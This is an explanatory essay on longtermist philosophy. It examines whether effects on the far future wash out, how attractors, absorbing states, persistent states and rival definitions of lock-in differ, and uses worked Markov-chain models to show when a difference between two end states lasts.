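# Attractor states, absorbing states and lock-in as routes to predictable long-run influence

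## Why effects on the far future might fade, and the proposed exception

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Calls to plan ahead on climate change or poverty usually concern decades, or at most a century. Longtermists, by contrast, take seriously the idea that the right choice today may depend on its effects thousands or even millions of years from now, as Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad explain in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025).

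The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend a stronger version in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021). They argue that in the most important decisions people face today, the options that are close to best overall are also close to best for the far future, and do much more good then than in the near future. They define the far future as everything after roughly the next hundred years. The decisions they have in mind are a society's choice of how to spend its money and an individual's choice of a charity or a career.

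The argument relies on expected value, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300 has an expected value of £3. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) use that example and then apply the same calculation to the human population. If there is only a one in a thousand chance that humanity lasts for the billion years in which the Earth remains habitable, with ten billion people living in each century, the expected number of future people is at least a hundred trillion, more than 10,000 times the number alive now. They add the moral premise that a good or bad event matters equally whenever it happens. Given a choice between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two in a hundred years, with no other consequences, they think it clear that one should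 save the two.

Neither premise establishes that anyone can do much for all these people. Greaves and MacAskill's 2019 draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* contains a small formula that makes the gap visible. Take two actions, and let ΔS be the average yearly difference between their expected values over the near future, which lasts t years. Let ΔL be the average yearly difference over the rest of time, up to some final year T. The whole difference between the actions is

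t × ΔS + (T − t) × ΔL.

If the near future is a century and civilisation has a 1% chance of lasting a billion years, the expected length of the long run is about ten million years, or 100,000 centuries. The long-run term is therefore larger than the short-run term whenever ΔL is more than a hundred-thousandth of ΔS. But ΔL is an average over the whole long run, so if the difference between the two actions fades after a few centuries, ΔL may fall below even this low threshold.

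### The washing-out hypothesis

The washing-out hypothesis, as Greaves and MacAskill call it, is that the expected difference between the actions open to us shrinks so fast over time that near-term effects usually decide which action has the higher expected value. They accept that this is true of some decisions. If it were true of all of them, strong longtermism would be false no matter how many people live in the future.

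Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2019) states the idea in terms of probabilities. Two options may give different chances that the world will be in some important condition at time t, such as one where the species survives or institutions are just. According to what Tarsney calls the Pessimistic Thesis, the gap between those chances narrows as t grows, quickly enough that most of the difference in expected value lies in the near future. For example, a reform campaign might raise the chance of just institutions a century from now from 50% to 60%. A pessimist can accept this and still hold that the chance of just institutions a million years from now will be practically the same whether or not anyone ran the campaign.

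There are decent reasons to expect this. Tarsney lists three: expert forecasts of politics and economics often do little better than chance, complex systems can magnify tiny differences in their starting conditions, and it is hard to find people who correctly foresaw the effects of their own choices even a few centuries out. The founders of some family fortunes may be an exception. Schwitzgebel (2023) points out in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* that everyone born between now and the distant future will have plans of their own and will be better placed than we are to influence it.

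Schwitzgebel also shows how quickly modest losses compound. Suppose that in each century there is a 50% chance that something cancels the good an action was doing. A billion years contains ten million centuries, so the chance that the effect lasts to the end is one in 2 to the power of ten million, a number about three million digits long. If the action does one unit of good in the first century, its expected good is half a unit in the second, a quarter in the third and so on, and all the later centuries together add about one more unit. A second century alone would add as much if the effect held steady. The 50% is an illustrative guess, and Schwitzgebel does not claim to know the real rate of loss. But for any constant rate that is not extremely small, the length of the future makes almost no difference to the total, as long as each century has about the same amount at stake.

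The claim that effects fade concerns expected effects. The same claim about actual effects is almost certainly false. Even going to the shops on one day rather than another slightly changes who meets whom and when, and so which children are conceived and who is alive in every later generation. Schwitzgebel makes a similar point about physics, arguing that raising a hand alters the paths of particles, which alter the paths of others, without end. The actual consequences of a shopping trip may therefore be huge and last as long as there are people, but nobody can tell whether they will be good or bad. For each chance that the trip leads to the birth of a great benefactor, there seems to be an equal chance that it leads to the birth of a tyrant, so these possibilities cancel on average. Greaves and MacAskill use *ex post* for how things in fact turn out and *ex ante* for what a person could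 reasonably expect when choosing.

A counterexample to the washing-out hypothesis has to be an action whose lasting effect is foreseeably more likely to go in one direction than another. An accident that changed the course of a thousand years does not qualify, because no one could have chosen it for that result.

### The four conditions

Greaves and MacAskill reply by describing a kind of situation in which expected effects would not fade, and then arguing that we are in it. They do not claim that people are better forecasters than the pessimists suppose. Each detailed condition the world could be in at one moment can be pictured as a point in a vast space, and history as a path that wanders through it. There may be some regions where the path, once it enters, can be expected to stay for an extremely long time. Greaves and MacAskill call these persistent states (the 2019 draft called them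 attractor states, and the two terms are not quite equivalent). "End state" is a more general name for any very long-lasting condition the world might settle into.

Given that picture, their recipe for a lasting influence has four conditions:

1. Two or more persistent states exist.
2. These states differ significantly in value.
3. The world is not yet in any of them, but may settle into one in the foreseeable future.
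4. Something we can do now changes the odds that it settles into a better one and not a worse one.

Greaves and colleagues give the example of a gusty wind blowing a golf ball around a putting green. While the ball is on the turf, the wind keeps moving it, so a small push now will soon make no predictable difference to its position. If the ball drops into a hole, it stays there. A push that makes it more likely to drop into one hole than another therefore has a lasting effect, because the wind can't move the ball once it is in a hole.

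The conditions matter because the expected gain from an action is roughly the product of the change it makes in the odds of reaching the better state, the difference in value between the two states per century, and the number of centuries that difference is expected to last. A very small change in the odds can still produce a large product. On Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of the future population, a hundred trillion lives, lowering the near-term risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives. But if any factor is zero, the expected gain is zero. If only one persistent state is available, the world ends up there whatever we do, and if two are equally good, it does not matter which one the world enters. Timing matters for a different reason. If the world will not settle for another million years, the effects of an action today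 must last that long to influence where it settles, and the washing-out hypothesis applies to them as it does to any other effects.

The leading example does not fit the wording perfectly. Greaves and MacAskill treat humanity's non-existence and its continued existence as two persistent states, but humanity already exists, so the world is in one of them now. The timing condition makes better sense here if read as a claim that the world could soon leave its present state for one it cannot leave. That reading loses some of the symmetry of the golf green, because extinction is clearly a persistent state, while survival as we have it today may not be.

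### What has to be foreseen

The argument for longtermism requires predicting very few features of the world a million years from now. A common objection is that nobody can predict that world, and this is true of most of its features.

In Tarsney's account, a longtermist has to be able to foresee that choosing one option over another will make a lasting difference to something of value. Some predictions about the remote future are easy but don't meet this standard. One can be confident that the observable universe will contain more than a hundred stars in a billion years, but nobody can alter the number of stars. Someone who points a laser at the sky can predict that in a billion years some photons will be travelling through a region of space they would not otherwise have reached, but where the photons are does not matter.

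Under the four conditions, that task has two parts, which are to identify a near-term event that would decide which state the world enters and to find a reason to think that state would last. Suppose a large asteroid is on course to strike the Earth this century. Judging that deflecting it would matter in a million years requires knowing that the impact might kill everyone and that humans, once extinct, would be very unlikely to evolve again. Present-day astronomy and biology can inform both judgements. Neither requires knowing what languages people will speak in a million years, how they will govern themselves or what they will want.

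This reply is sound but only partly removes the difficulty, because "the state would last" is itself a demanding claim about the far future. Schwitzgebel imagines that humanity survives the next 10,000 years, nearly eliminates the risk of destroying itself and fixes good values in place, after which the chance of losing all this is only 1% in every million years. That would be more stable than anything in history, yet the chance that it lasts a billion years is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. One also has to be right about which state is better for beings who may be very unlike us.

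Another objection is that empires, religions and forms of government have come and gone, so perhaps nothing in human affairs ever settles. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, responds by comparing history to a roulette wheel. The ball's position is unpredictable while the wheel spins, but the ball always comes to rest in one slot, so past turbulence doesn't prove that turbulence will continue. The analogy gives less support to the rest of the argument. A roulette wheel is built with slots, but whether history has anything like them is the point in dispute. Players also can't influence where the ball lands on a fair wheel, so a world that resembled one would meet the condition about settling but not the one about changing the odds.

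Human extinction is the standard example of an end state that meets all four conditions, and many people who otherwise doubt long-range influence accept it. The Forethought essay rejects the view that extinction is the only such case. On that view, we can affect whether there is a long future, but the effects of any attempt to make it better will fade. The other proposed example is the lock-in of values or institutions, in which those who hold power at some crucial time fix the character of civilisation for as long as it lasts. MacAskill thinks such events are fairly likely within our lifetimes, chiefly because of what advanced AI would make possible. Schwitzgebel thinks it unlikely that we could bind intelligent and creative descendants forever to our present values. In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) agree that values could lock in, but doubt that concern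 for the long-term future would be among them while human beings remain partial to themselves and those close to them.

The second case, lock-in, matters because the value of preventing extinction depends on contested moral views. Some philosophers hold that we have reason to make people's lives go well but no reason to create additional people with good lives. On that view, as Greaves and colleagues concede, extinction would not be so bad. Others expect future lives to contain more suffering than happiness, in which case survival may be worse than extinction. Neither view gives the same grounds for indifference between a good and a bad civilisation if one or the other will exist anyway and both would last equally long. Lock-in can therefore matter on more moral theories than extinction does, but its permanence is harder to believe in. Because an end state can meet some of the four conditions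 and fail others, the discussion below takes them in turn, starting with what makes a state persistent.

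## What counts as an attractor, an absorbing state, a persistent state or lock-in

A hole on a golf green has three useful properties: a ball near the rim rolls in, a ball nudged inside the hole settles back to the bottom, and the wind never carries the ball out. A condition of the world may have only some of these properties. The world could stay for a very long time in a condition that nothing drew it towards, or it could move strongly towards a condition that one large shock would end. Writers on lasting influence use several terms for end states, and these terms refer to different properties, so an argument that works for an absorbing state may fail for an attractor.

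### Attractors and absorbing states

"Attractor" is a term from the theory of dynamical systems, the branch of mathematics that studies how things change over time according to a fixed rule. An attractor is a set of conditions that meets three requirements:

- A system that starts in the set stays in it.
- A system that starts close enough to the set moves towards it, and comes as near to it as you like if you wait long enough.
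- No smaller set inside it meets the other two requirements.

All the starting points from which the system approaches an attractor make up its basin of attraction.

Suppose a system is described by a single number, x, which changes at the rate x − x³. The rate is zero when x is −1, 0 or 1, so a system at any of those values stays there. If x is 0.7, the rate is about +0.36 and x climbs towards 1. If x is 1.3, the rate is about −0.90 and x falls back towards 1. The same happens around −1. So 1 and −1 are attractors. The basin of 1 is the positive numbers, and the basin of −1 is the negative numbers. Zero is a resting point but not an attractor, because any small push sends x away from it.

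In this system, most pushes have no lasting effect. If x is resting at 1 and something pushes it down by 0.3, it returns to 1. A push of 1.2 takes it to −0.2, across the boundary between the basins, and it then moves to −1 and stays there. Someone who knows only whether x is positive or negative can tell where it will end up, which is why attractors appeal to people who want to predict the far future from crude information. But if x changed at the rate −x instead, it would approach zero from every starting point, so its far future would be predictable but no push could change it.

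An attractor can be a repeating pattern as well as a resting point. A clock's pendulum returns to its usual swing after a light tap, so the repeating swing is the attractor. A real system may not stay at an attractor forever, because the definition assumes that nothing interferes with the system's rule. If random shocks of every size can occur, one will eventually push x from 1 across zero, though this may take an enormously long time if the typical shock is small.

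An absorbing state belongs to a different kind of model, the Markov chain, which moves between states in steps. The chances of each next move depend only on the present state. A state is absorbing if the chance of leaving it is exactly zero. In the board game Snakes and Ladders, for example, a token's next square depends only on its current square and the roll of the die, and a token that reaches the last square stays there. A state can be absorbing even if the chain has only one chance in a trillion of ever entering it.

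If a chain has a finite number of states and can reach an absorbing state from each of them, it will eventually enter an absorbing state with probability one. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman use similar reasoning in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a paper on whether advanced AI could make institutions last for millions of years. They argue that if society has some fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, we should expect it to end up in one eventually. This conclusion depends on the chance not shrinking towards zero. They reply that if stable states ever became permanently very unlikely, this would suggest that society had already stabilised to some extent.

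In his Forethought essay, MacAskill mentions that one could model a locked-in condition as an absorbing state when time moves in steps, or as an attracting fixed point (an attractor consisting of a single resting point) when time flows continuously. An absorbing state survives every shock because the model contains no way out, while an attracting fixed point is only sure to survive small ones. Absorbing states are idealisations. A state with an exit rate of one in a million per century is not absorbing, although the world would stay in it for a million centuries on average. Whether the difference between such a state and an absorbing one matters depends on how long the future is, which is the subject of the worked model in the next section.

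### Persistent states

Greaves and MacAskill define a persistent state in terms of S, the set of all the fine-grained states that the world could be in at a moment. A persistent state is a subset A of S such that, whenever the world is in A, the expected time it remains there is extremely long. The world need not be drawn towards A, or be certain to stay there forever. A great deal can change while the world stays in A, because A can contain many different fine-grained states. The set of states in which humanity exists, for instance, includes both the Stone Age and the present day.

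The expected time is an average, so it can be long even when the most likely outcome is short. A 1% chance of lasting a billion years is enough to make humanity's survival count as persistent, even if it will probably be brief. An argument about expected value needs an average, but a reader who hears that survival is a "persistent state" may conclude that survival is likely.

Greaves and MacAskill's 2019 draft defined an attractor state as a subset of S, the set of possible states of the world, in which the world, once there, "tends to remain" for an extremely long time. It counted survival as an attractor only "to a lesser extent" than extinction. The 2021 version drops that qualification and calls survival a persistent state because humanity's expected persistence is vast. The later definition therefore admits cases that the earlier one leaves in doubt, such as a future with a 1% chance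 of lasting, which does not tend to last.

The newer word also fits the definition better, because even the 2019 draft did not require a basin of attraction. But "attractor" implied two claims that longtermists now have to argue for separately if they want to make them. One is that the world will move into the state from many different starting points. Extinction shows why this cannot be taken for granted. It does have a basin, since a human population too small to sustain itself would dwindle to nothing, but eight billion people are nowhere near it, so only a catastrophe would drive humanity extinct.

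The other is that the world will return to the state after a disturbance. This matters little for extinction, since nobody would be left to disturb it, but a lot for institutions. Someone might give the same expected lifetime to a regime that has lasted because nobody has rebelled and to one that has put down a hundred rebellions and rebuilt itself each time. Over a million years, though, rebellions, plagues and mistakes are close to certain, so a forecast that either regime will last that long needs an account of how it would recover from them.

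### Rival definitions of lock-in

People often use "lock-in" for the same idea without any mathematics. Ord (2020) defines lock-in as key aspects of civilisation's future becoming almost impossible to change. In *The precipice*, he describes the loss of humanity's long-term potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures", and he sorts existential catastrophes by what gets locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form. *Value lock-in*, a 2022 entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, applies the idea to values, describing a state in which the values determining the long-term future of life from Earth "can no longer be altered".

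Applying Ord's definition means specifying who has which options. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject the definition because this is often hard when someone has created the agents to dislike certain changes. Suppose the founders of a world state design their successors, whether human or artificial, to abhor any amendment to its constitution. The successors have the votes to amend it and know exactly how, but they never will because they don't want to. MacAskill has the same complaint, and he regards powerful people who could change course but won't as one of the central cases that the term should cover.

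Riedel (2021), in *Value lock-in notes*, avoids the question of ability by looking only at what the decision-maker values. He uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's notion of a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The singleton's values are locked in if it is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and its values do not change over time. The lock-in is global if it covers all life that originated on Earth. This definition is clear, but it is better read as one way lock-in can happen than as a general account of lock-in, because it excludes cases such as two rival powers that keep their values and borders for a billion years.

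Riedel's later paper with Finnveden and Shulman defines lock-in more broadly, in terms of uncertainty. A feature of the long-run future is locked in at some time if its outcome was notably uncertain before then, and afterwards only a much smaller set of outcomes has a non-trivial probability. Their examples are human extinction and a wave of space settlement by independent groups after which global coordination is permanently infeasible.

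A definition based on uncertainty has to say whose uncertainty matters. If historians found a forgotten treaty that fixes the world's borders forever, our uncertainty would fall when they found it, even though the borders had been fixed since the treaty was signed. Finnveden and colleagues therefore imagine an observer who has seen how millions of civilisations like ours turned out. This observer knows far more than we do but still treats effectively unpredictable things, such as the weather or the exact DNA of future people, as random. Calling an institution "50% likely to be very stable" then means that we think there is a 50% chance that such an observer would give it a high chance of lasting.

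On this definition, lock-in can happen long before the feature exists. A treaty that divides up the stars could lock in who owns them a thousand years before anybody reaches one. Values could also become highly stable without any single moment when lock-in took place. The paper describes a dominant power that at first invests only enough in stability to last a few decades, then uses those decades to secure a few centuries, and so on. It also describes groups that are reluctant to fix their values at the start and become more confident of them over hundreds of years of reflection.

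The three authors worry most about global value lock-in. Before it, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values. Afterwards, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it. The authors also use the term for cases that eventually end, if they last at least millions of years and make a substantial difference to how valuable the long-run future is. One example is a lock-in that ends when our descendants meet an alien civilisation after a billion years.

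"Notable", "significant" and "non-trivial" are all matters of degree. MacAskill thinks this is the best available definition of lock-in, and for him the vagueness shows that lock-in is just a large amount of something more basic, which he calls persistent path-dependence. An effect has this property if it meets three conditions:

1. It could easily not have happened, if history had gone differently.
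2. It can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of the lifetime of civilisation, assuming that this lifetime is long.
3. It should change our estimate of how good civilisation will be, even in the very distant future.

A shopping trip that alters who is born meets the first two conditions but not the third. If every society would eventually arrive at the same values, reaching them would meet the second condition and perhaps the third, but not the first.

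MacAskill also prefers the new term for a practical reason. When he circulated drafts, "lock-in" caused a lot of confusion, and he thinks it may lead people to underestimate what they could achieve by changing civilisation's course without fixing anything in place. That seems right, because the expected-value argument needs only a lasting difference in the odds. But saying that an event has persistently path-dependent effects is almost the same as saying that its expected effects do not wash out, so the new term can't be a reason to believe that they don't. A persistent state is at least a proposed explanation, because it includes a claim about the condition the world would have to stay in for the effect to continue.

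### Six test cases

The definitions agree about easy examples, so it helps to compare them on some hard ones:

- **Extinction.** No humans are left, and nothing like them evolves again.
- **Unbending ruler.** One ruler governs the world, could change course on any day, and never will.
- **Boom and bust.** Civilisation grows and collapses in an endless cycle.
- **Scattered settlers.** Independent groups spread through space in different directions, and nobody can ever coordinate them again.
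- **Open-minded society.** People have reflected on their values for centuries and are unlikely to change their minds, but they would listen to a new argument.
- **Lasting origin.** One country comes to dominate the world. Its system of government later changes completely, but the world is still better or worse because that country, and not a rival, came out on top.

All the answers below assume that history could have gone otherwise.

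| Definition | Extinction | Unbending ruler | Boom and bust | Scattered settlers | Open-minded society | Lasting origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractor | Yes, with a small basin | If the regime recovers from shocks | If the cycle recovers from shocks | Not necessarily | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Absorbing state | Almost exactly | Yes | Only the cycle as a whole | Yes | No | Only the fact of the origin |
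| Persistent state | Yes | Yes | Only the cycle as a whole | Yes | Yes | Depends on the description |
| Lock-in as near-impossibility of change | Yes | Not for the ruler | If nobody can stop the cycle | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Lock-in as one world decision-maker with stable values | No | If the ruler is an AGI | No | No | No | Only if the first values survive |
| Lock-in as a sharp fall in uncertainty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
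| Global value lock-in | No | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Yes | Only if the first values survive |
| Persistent path-dependence | Yes | Yes | If it is foreseeably better or worse | If it is foreseeably better or worse | Yes | Yes |

The unbending ruler is an easy case because the description says "never". Real rulers are less certain. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill allows that a global dictator might later give up power or reflect at length on what to value, so the range of possible futures might stay open. He still counts the dictatorship as persistently path-dependent, because a dictator may well want to entrench their own power and would face no pressure to justify their moral views to critics. The dictatorship changes the probabilities of later outcomes even if it settles nothing, and a definition based on what people can or can't do does not capture that change.

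The cases of the cycle and the settlers show the difference between a condition that lasts and one that matters. If the settlers can never reunite, their separation is permanent, but it is far from obvious whether a thousand separate civilisations are better or worse than one. Without a view on that, nobody has a reason to steer towards the scattering or away from it.

Finnveden and colleagues admit that their uncertainty definition has a drawback. It counts an open-minded society as locked in if it is unlikely to change its mind because it has already thought so hard, just as it does a society that rashly fixed one person's current best guess. An outside observer would predict little change in either, but only the open-minded society would act on a convincing new argument. Elsewhere in the paper they express this difference by saying what a feature is stable against. They suggest it may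 be good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. A claim that some set of values is locked in should therefore come with a list of what could still change those values.

MacAskill's example of a lasting origin is whether the United States or China dominates the world after somebody creates superintelligent AI that does what its makers intend. He expects that governance might change dramatically in either case, but that the expected value of the future would still depend on which country dominated. He also thinks the American founders may turn out to have had a similarly lasting influence, if institutions enforced by AI carry a modified version of their liberal values into the far future.

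This case is hard to model as a Markov chain. If the states are systems of government, the chain's future depends only on the current system, not on who set it up. Adding the origin to each state's description would make "a world that the United States once dominated" absorbing, since nobody can change the past, but it would do the same for "a world in which someone went shopping last Tuesday". A fact about the past has lasting importance only if it continues to affect how good the world is, and that doesn't depend on how we define the states.

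### The problem of grain

How long a state lasts depends on how finely one describes it. The set of every condition the world could be in is a persistent state, because the world will never leave it, but it is uninformative. The finest description specifies one exact arrangement of every particle, which the world leaves at once. Any informative claim that a condition will last relies on a description between these extremes.

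Merging persistent states always produces another persistent state. If A and B are both persistent, so is the set of conditions that belong to either, because a world that starts in A spends at least as long in the merged set as it does in A, and the same goes for B. Extinction and survival are both persistent on Greaves and MacAskill's account, so "humanity either exists or doesn't" is persistent too. But merging can remove the difference in value that made the states worth distinguishing.

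MacAskill does not define lock-in as a state that persists with high probability, partly because whether something meets that definition depends on how finely states are described. If the description is too coarse, a "common-sense utopia" that persisted for thousands of years could count as locked in, although intuitively it is not. A civilisation trapped in cycles of boom and bust has the opposite problem: if the description is too fine, it never counts as locked in, because it keeps moving between phases.

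It helps to choose the grain of description by looking at value, as Greaves and MacAskill's 2019 draft does with climate change. Climate change could leave civilisation poorer indefinitely, reduce the population the planet can support or permanently destroy ecosystems. In a footnote, they doubt whether a changed climate is an attractor state in the sense they need. It may be one if a warmer planet is permanently worse to live on. But if the main harm is a costly, temporary period of adaptation, the loss of value might end after a few generations even if the climate stayed different for a very long time. They find it unclear which is true. The temperature record would look the same either way, so temperature is the wrong grain of description for this purpose.

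Human extinction is as lasting as a state can be, but it could be followed by either an empty planet or a thriving one. MacAskill thinks that if other mammals survived us, another species would probably build a civilisation in the time the Earth has left. To judge how bad extinction would be, we therefore have to estimate how likely each outcome is.

A useful description of a persistent state picks out something that both lasts and differs in expected value from the alternatives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a world government is equally likely to be good, worth 10 units of value per century, or bad, worth −10, and that having no world government is worth zero. If "there is a world government" stays true forever once it is true, it is a perfect persistent state, but bringing it about has an expected value of zero. Separating good governments from bad ones gives a difference of 20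 units per century, which would make the choice between them enormously important. This holds only if good governments stay good. If the world government swings between good and bad every few centuries, the finer states are not persistent, and the effect of starting with a good one soon fades.

In that world, only the coarse state lasts, and it makes no difference, so no description yields states that both last and differ in value. This is the washing-out hypothesis expressed in terms of states. It shows how an argument for lasting influence can go wrong without any obvious error. Someone might use a coarse description to establish that some world order or other will endure, then use a fine one to show that world orders differ hugely in value. Both claims could be true even if nobody's choice of world order made any lasting difference. An argument about influence has to use the same description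 throughout.

MacAskill focuses on whether values persist, which he thinks matters much more than whether a particular individual or government does. He includes values that specify how they should be revised. By this standard, a society that changes all its laws by a method it settled on long ago has stayed in the same state, so someone seeking lasting influence would have to influence the method. The method may not determine how good the results will be, since two societies could apply the same procedure for reflection and reach very different outcomes.

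## A worked model of when a difference between two states lasts

A two-state Markov chain can show how fast a difference fades and what would stop it from fading. In this model, the world is either good or bad and changes state at most once a century. In any century, a good world turns bad with probability a, and a bad world turns good with probability b. These probabilities are the exit rates.

### Two states

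Suppose a is 2%, b is 1%, and a reform campaign raises the chance that the world starts out good from 50% to 60%. A century later, the chance that the world is good is 60% × 98% + 40% × 1% = 59.2% with the campaign, and 50% × 98% + 50% × 1% = 49.5% without it. The gap has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 9.7.

The same thing happens every century. If x is the chance that the world is good now, the chance a century later is

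x(1 − a) + (1 − x)b = b + (1 − a − b)x.

The lone b on the right doesn't depend on the initial action, so it cancels when we subtract one action's figure from the other's, leaving the previous century's gap multiplied by (1 − a − b). After t centuries the gap is (1 − a − b)^t times its original size, and the sum over all centuries is 1/(a + b) times the original gap.

This factor can also be derived more intuitively. Suppose one of three things happens each century. With chance a, an event leaves the world bad, and with chance b, an event leaves it good, whichever state it was in before. Otherwise nothing changes. The starting state matters only until the first such event, and the chance that none has happened after t centuries is (1 − a − b)^t.

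With exit rates of 2% and 1%, about 5% of the initial difference remains after 100 centuries, and over all time the difference adds up to the equivalent of 33 centuries at its initial size. The campaign's 10 points therefore add an expected 3.3 centuries in the good state, however long the future is. In the long run, the chance that the world is good settles at b/(a + b), which is one third, with or without the campaign. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Finite Markov Chains* does the same calculation for a frog that hops between two lily pads. The frog leaves the east pad with chance 20% and the west pad with chance 10%, so its chance of being on the east pad also settles at one third, but much sooner.

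Now let b be zero, so that a bad world never recovers. About 13% of the difference remains after 100 centuries, and the total rises to 50 centuries. A push towards the good state is worth more when the bad state is permanent, because a world that starts out bad can no longer become good later. The advantage of starting out good therefore lasts longer. But a good world still has a 2% chance of turning bad each century, so every world turns bad eventually and the difference still vanishes.

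If both rates are zero, the difference lasts forever. The table adds a fourth case, in which the world has a one-in-a-million chance per century of leaving whichever state it is in.

| Exit rate of good state | Exit rate of bad state | Difference remaining after 100 centuries | Difference remaining after a million centuries | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 5% | Practically none | 33 centuries |
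| 2% | 0 | 13% | Practically none | 50 centuries |
| One in a million | One in a million | 99.98% | 14% | 500,000 centuries |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | No limit |

In the fourth case, whether a nearly absorbing state can be treated as absorbing depends on how long the future lasts. If it lasts a million years, or 10,000 centuries, 98% of the difference remains at the end, so the states are effectively permanent. If it lasts a billion years, the total advantage is only about a twentieth of what permanent states would give.

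Because the two exit rates add, the larger one mostly determines how fast the difference between the states fades. The total advantage is always between 50% and 100% of the average lifetime of the shorter-lived state. If the good state has an exit rate of 2%, cutting the bad state's rate from one in a million to zero has almost no effect on the total advantage.

### Why one end state is not enough

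Adding more states does not by itself make a difference last. If a chain has finitely many states and can get from each of them to every other, it has a single long-run distribution, as *Introduction to Finite Markov Chains* proves. Its probabilities approach that distribution from every starting point, unless the chain cycles through groups of states in a fixed order. The effect of the starting point therefore fades in a world with a thousand possible systems of government, each of which can eventually give way to any other, just as it does in a world with two.

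Lasting influence in such a model needs at least two end states that the world rarely or never leaves. If there is only one, every difference is temporary, because an action can only change how soon the world gets there.

LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* gives the example of a drunk man on a four-block stretch of road with his home at one end and a bar at the other. At each of the three corners in between, he is equally likely to walk left or right, and once he reaches home or the bar he stays there. He has a 25% chance of ending up in the bar if he starts from the corner nearest home, and a 50% chance if he starts from the middle corner. Leading him from the first of these corners to the second therefore makes a permanent difference to his prospects, although his next few steps are as random as before. If his home were locked, so that he always turned back, he would end up in the bar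 wherever he started.

Some ways of influencing the future don't require end states. Tarsney mentions a society whose moral values are equally likely to improve or deteriorate by one step in each period. Moving it up one step raises its expected position by one step at every later time, even though it never settles anywhere. This works only if the scale has no top or bottom. If the scale has ends and the society stays at whichever one it reaches first, the case is the same as that of the man between his home and the bar. If the society turns back at both ends, its expected position drifts to the middle and the effect of the push fades. Tarsney's other example is speeding up a good trend, such as economic growth, so that people at every later date are somewhat better off than they would have been. That advantage lasts only while the trend continues.

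### Postponing and preventing

The two-state model starts with the world already in a state. We are more interested in a world that has not settled yet. Call it an open society, and suppose that in each century it has a 3% chance of entering A, a permanently good order, and a 1% chance of entering B, a permanent tyranny. It stays open for 25 centuries on average. To find the chance f that it ends in B, note that it either enters B this century or stays open, in which case it faces the same prospects again:

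f = 1% + 96% × f.

This gives f = 25%, which is simply B's share of the total 4% chance of settling.

Suppose a treaty halves the risk of tyranny for one century and then lapses. The chance of entering B this century falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the chance of staying open rises to 96.5%. The eventual chance of B is then 0.5% + 96.5% × 25% = 24.625%. This is a fall of 0.375 percentage points, although the treaty cut this century's risk by 0.5 points. The remaining 0.125 points are the chance that the treaty prevents tyranny this century but the world falls into it later.

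Over a long future, preventing B is worth far more than postponing it. If the future lasts a million centuries, preventing B in 0.375% of worlds yields an expected 3,750 centuries free of tyranny, while postponing it by an average of 25 centuries in 0.125% of worlds yields about three years.

Reducing the risk of B prevents that outcome only in the spared worlds that later settle in A. The fraction that do is A's share of the total chance of settling, which here is three quarters. If the chances were reversed, with 1% for A and 3% for B, only a quarter of the spared worlds would escape B for good. If A did not exist, all of them would eventually fall into B. Multiplying a reduction in this century's risk by the whole value of the future therefore overstates the gain unless the spared worlds are safe from then on.

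The same reasoning applies to hastening the good outcome. Raising the chance of entering A from 3% to 3.5% for one century lowers the eventual chance of B by only 0.125 points, because three quarters of the worlds that enter A early would have reached it eventually anyway. Lowering it by the full half-point would require moving worlds that were about to enter B straight into A. A treaty that permanently halved the risk of entering B would do far more than one that lapsed, lowering the eventual chance of B from 25% to about 14%.

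### Tarsney's version

Tarsney's paper, published in final form in *Synthese* in 2023, develops the same idea in a more detailed model. He studies what he calls persistent-difference strategies. Someone identifies a state S that is better in expectation than its absence, and tries to bring S about in a world that would otherwise lack it, hoping that S will last and that its absence would have lasted too. The value of such a strategy depends on how much better S is, how much one can raise its probability, how long S lasts, and how long its absence would have lasted.

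The last of these is easy to forget. Suppose a country adopts a constitutional right that nobody will ever repeal, and any country without the right has a 10% chance per century of adopting it. The right lasts forever, but adopting it now gains the country only ten extra centuries with it, on average. Tarsney suspects that changes to institutions and values are often relatively easy to undo, and relatively easy to achieve later if the first attempt fails. He therefore expects their effects to fade faster than those of preventing an existential catastrophe.

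Tarsney calls the events that wipe out a difference exogenous nullifying events. They are exogenous because their probability does not depend on the action under consideration. When S is the existence of an intelligent civilisation within our reach, a negative nullifying event would be, for example, a self-destructive war. A positive one would be the evolution of another intelligent species on Earth, or the arrival of one from elsewhere. Either kind makes it irrelevant whether humanity survived the early danger. Tarsney writes r for their combined yearly rate, which corresponds to a + b, and the fraction of the difference that remains after t years is e^(−rt).

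He then compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would yield an expected 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on reducing existential risk would raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion. He reaches this deliberately low figure by supposing that all of humanity's labour over that period could add one percentage point to the chance of survival, then working out what share of that labour $1 million buys.

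If people stay on Earth and civilisation remains as valuable each year as it is today, reducing risk is the better option only if r is below about 0.000000012, or roughly one nullifying event every 80 million years. If they spread to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, the threshold is about 0.000135, or roughly one event every 7,400 years. The threshold is higher because the number of stars within reach increases roughly with the cube of time, so for a while the value at stake grows faster than the remaining difference between the two states shrinks. With r at one in 100,000 a year, the yearly gain keeps rising for 300,000 years, and 99% of the total gain arrives within about a million years.

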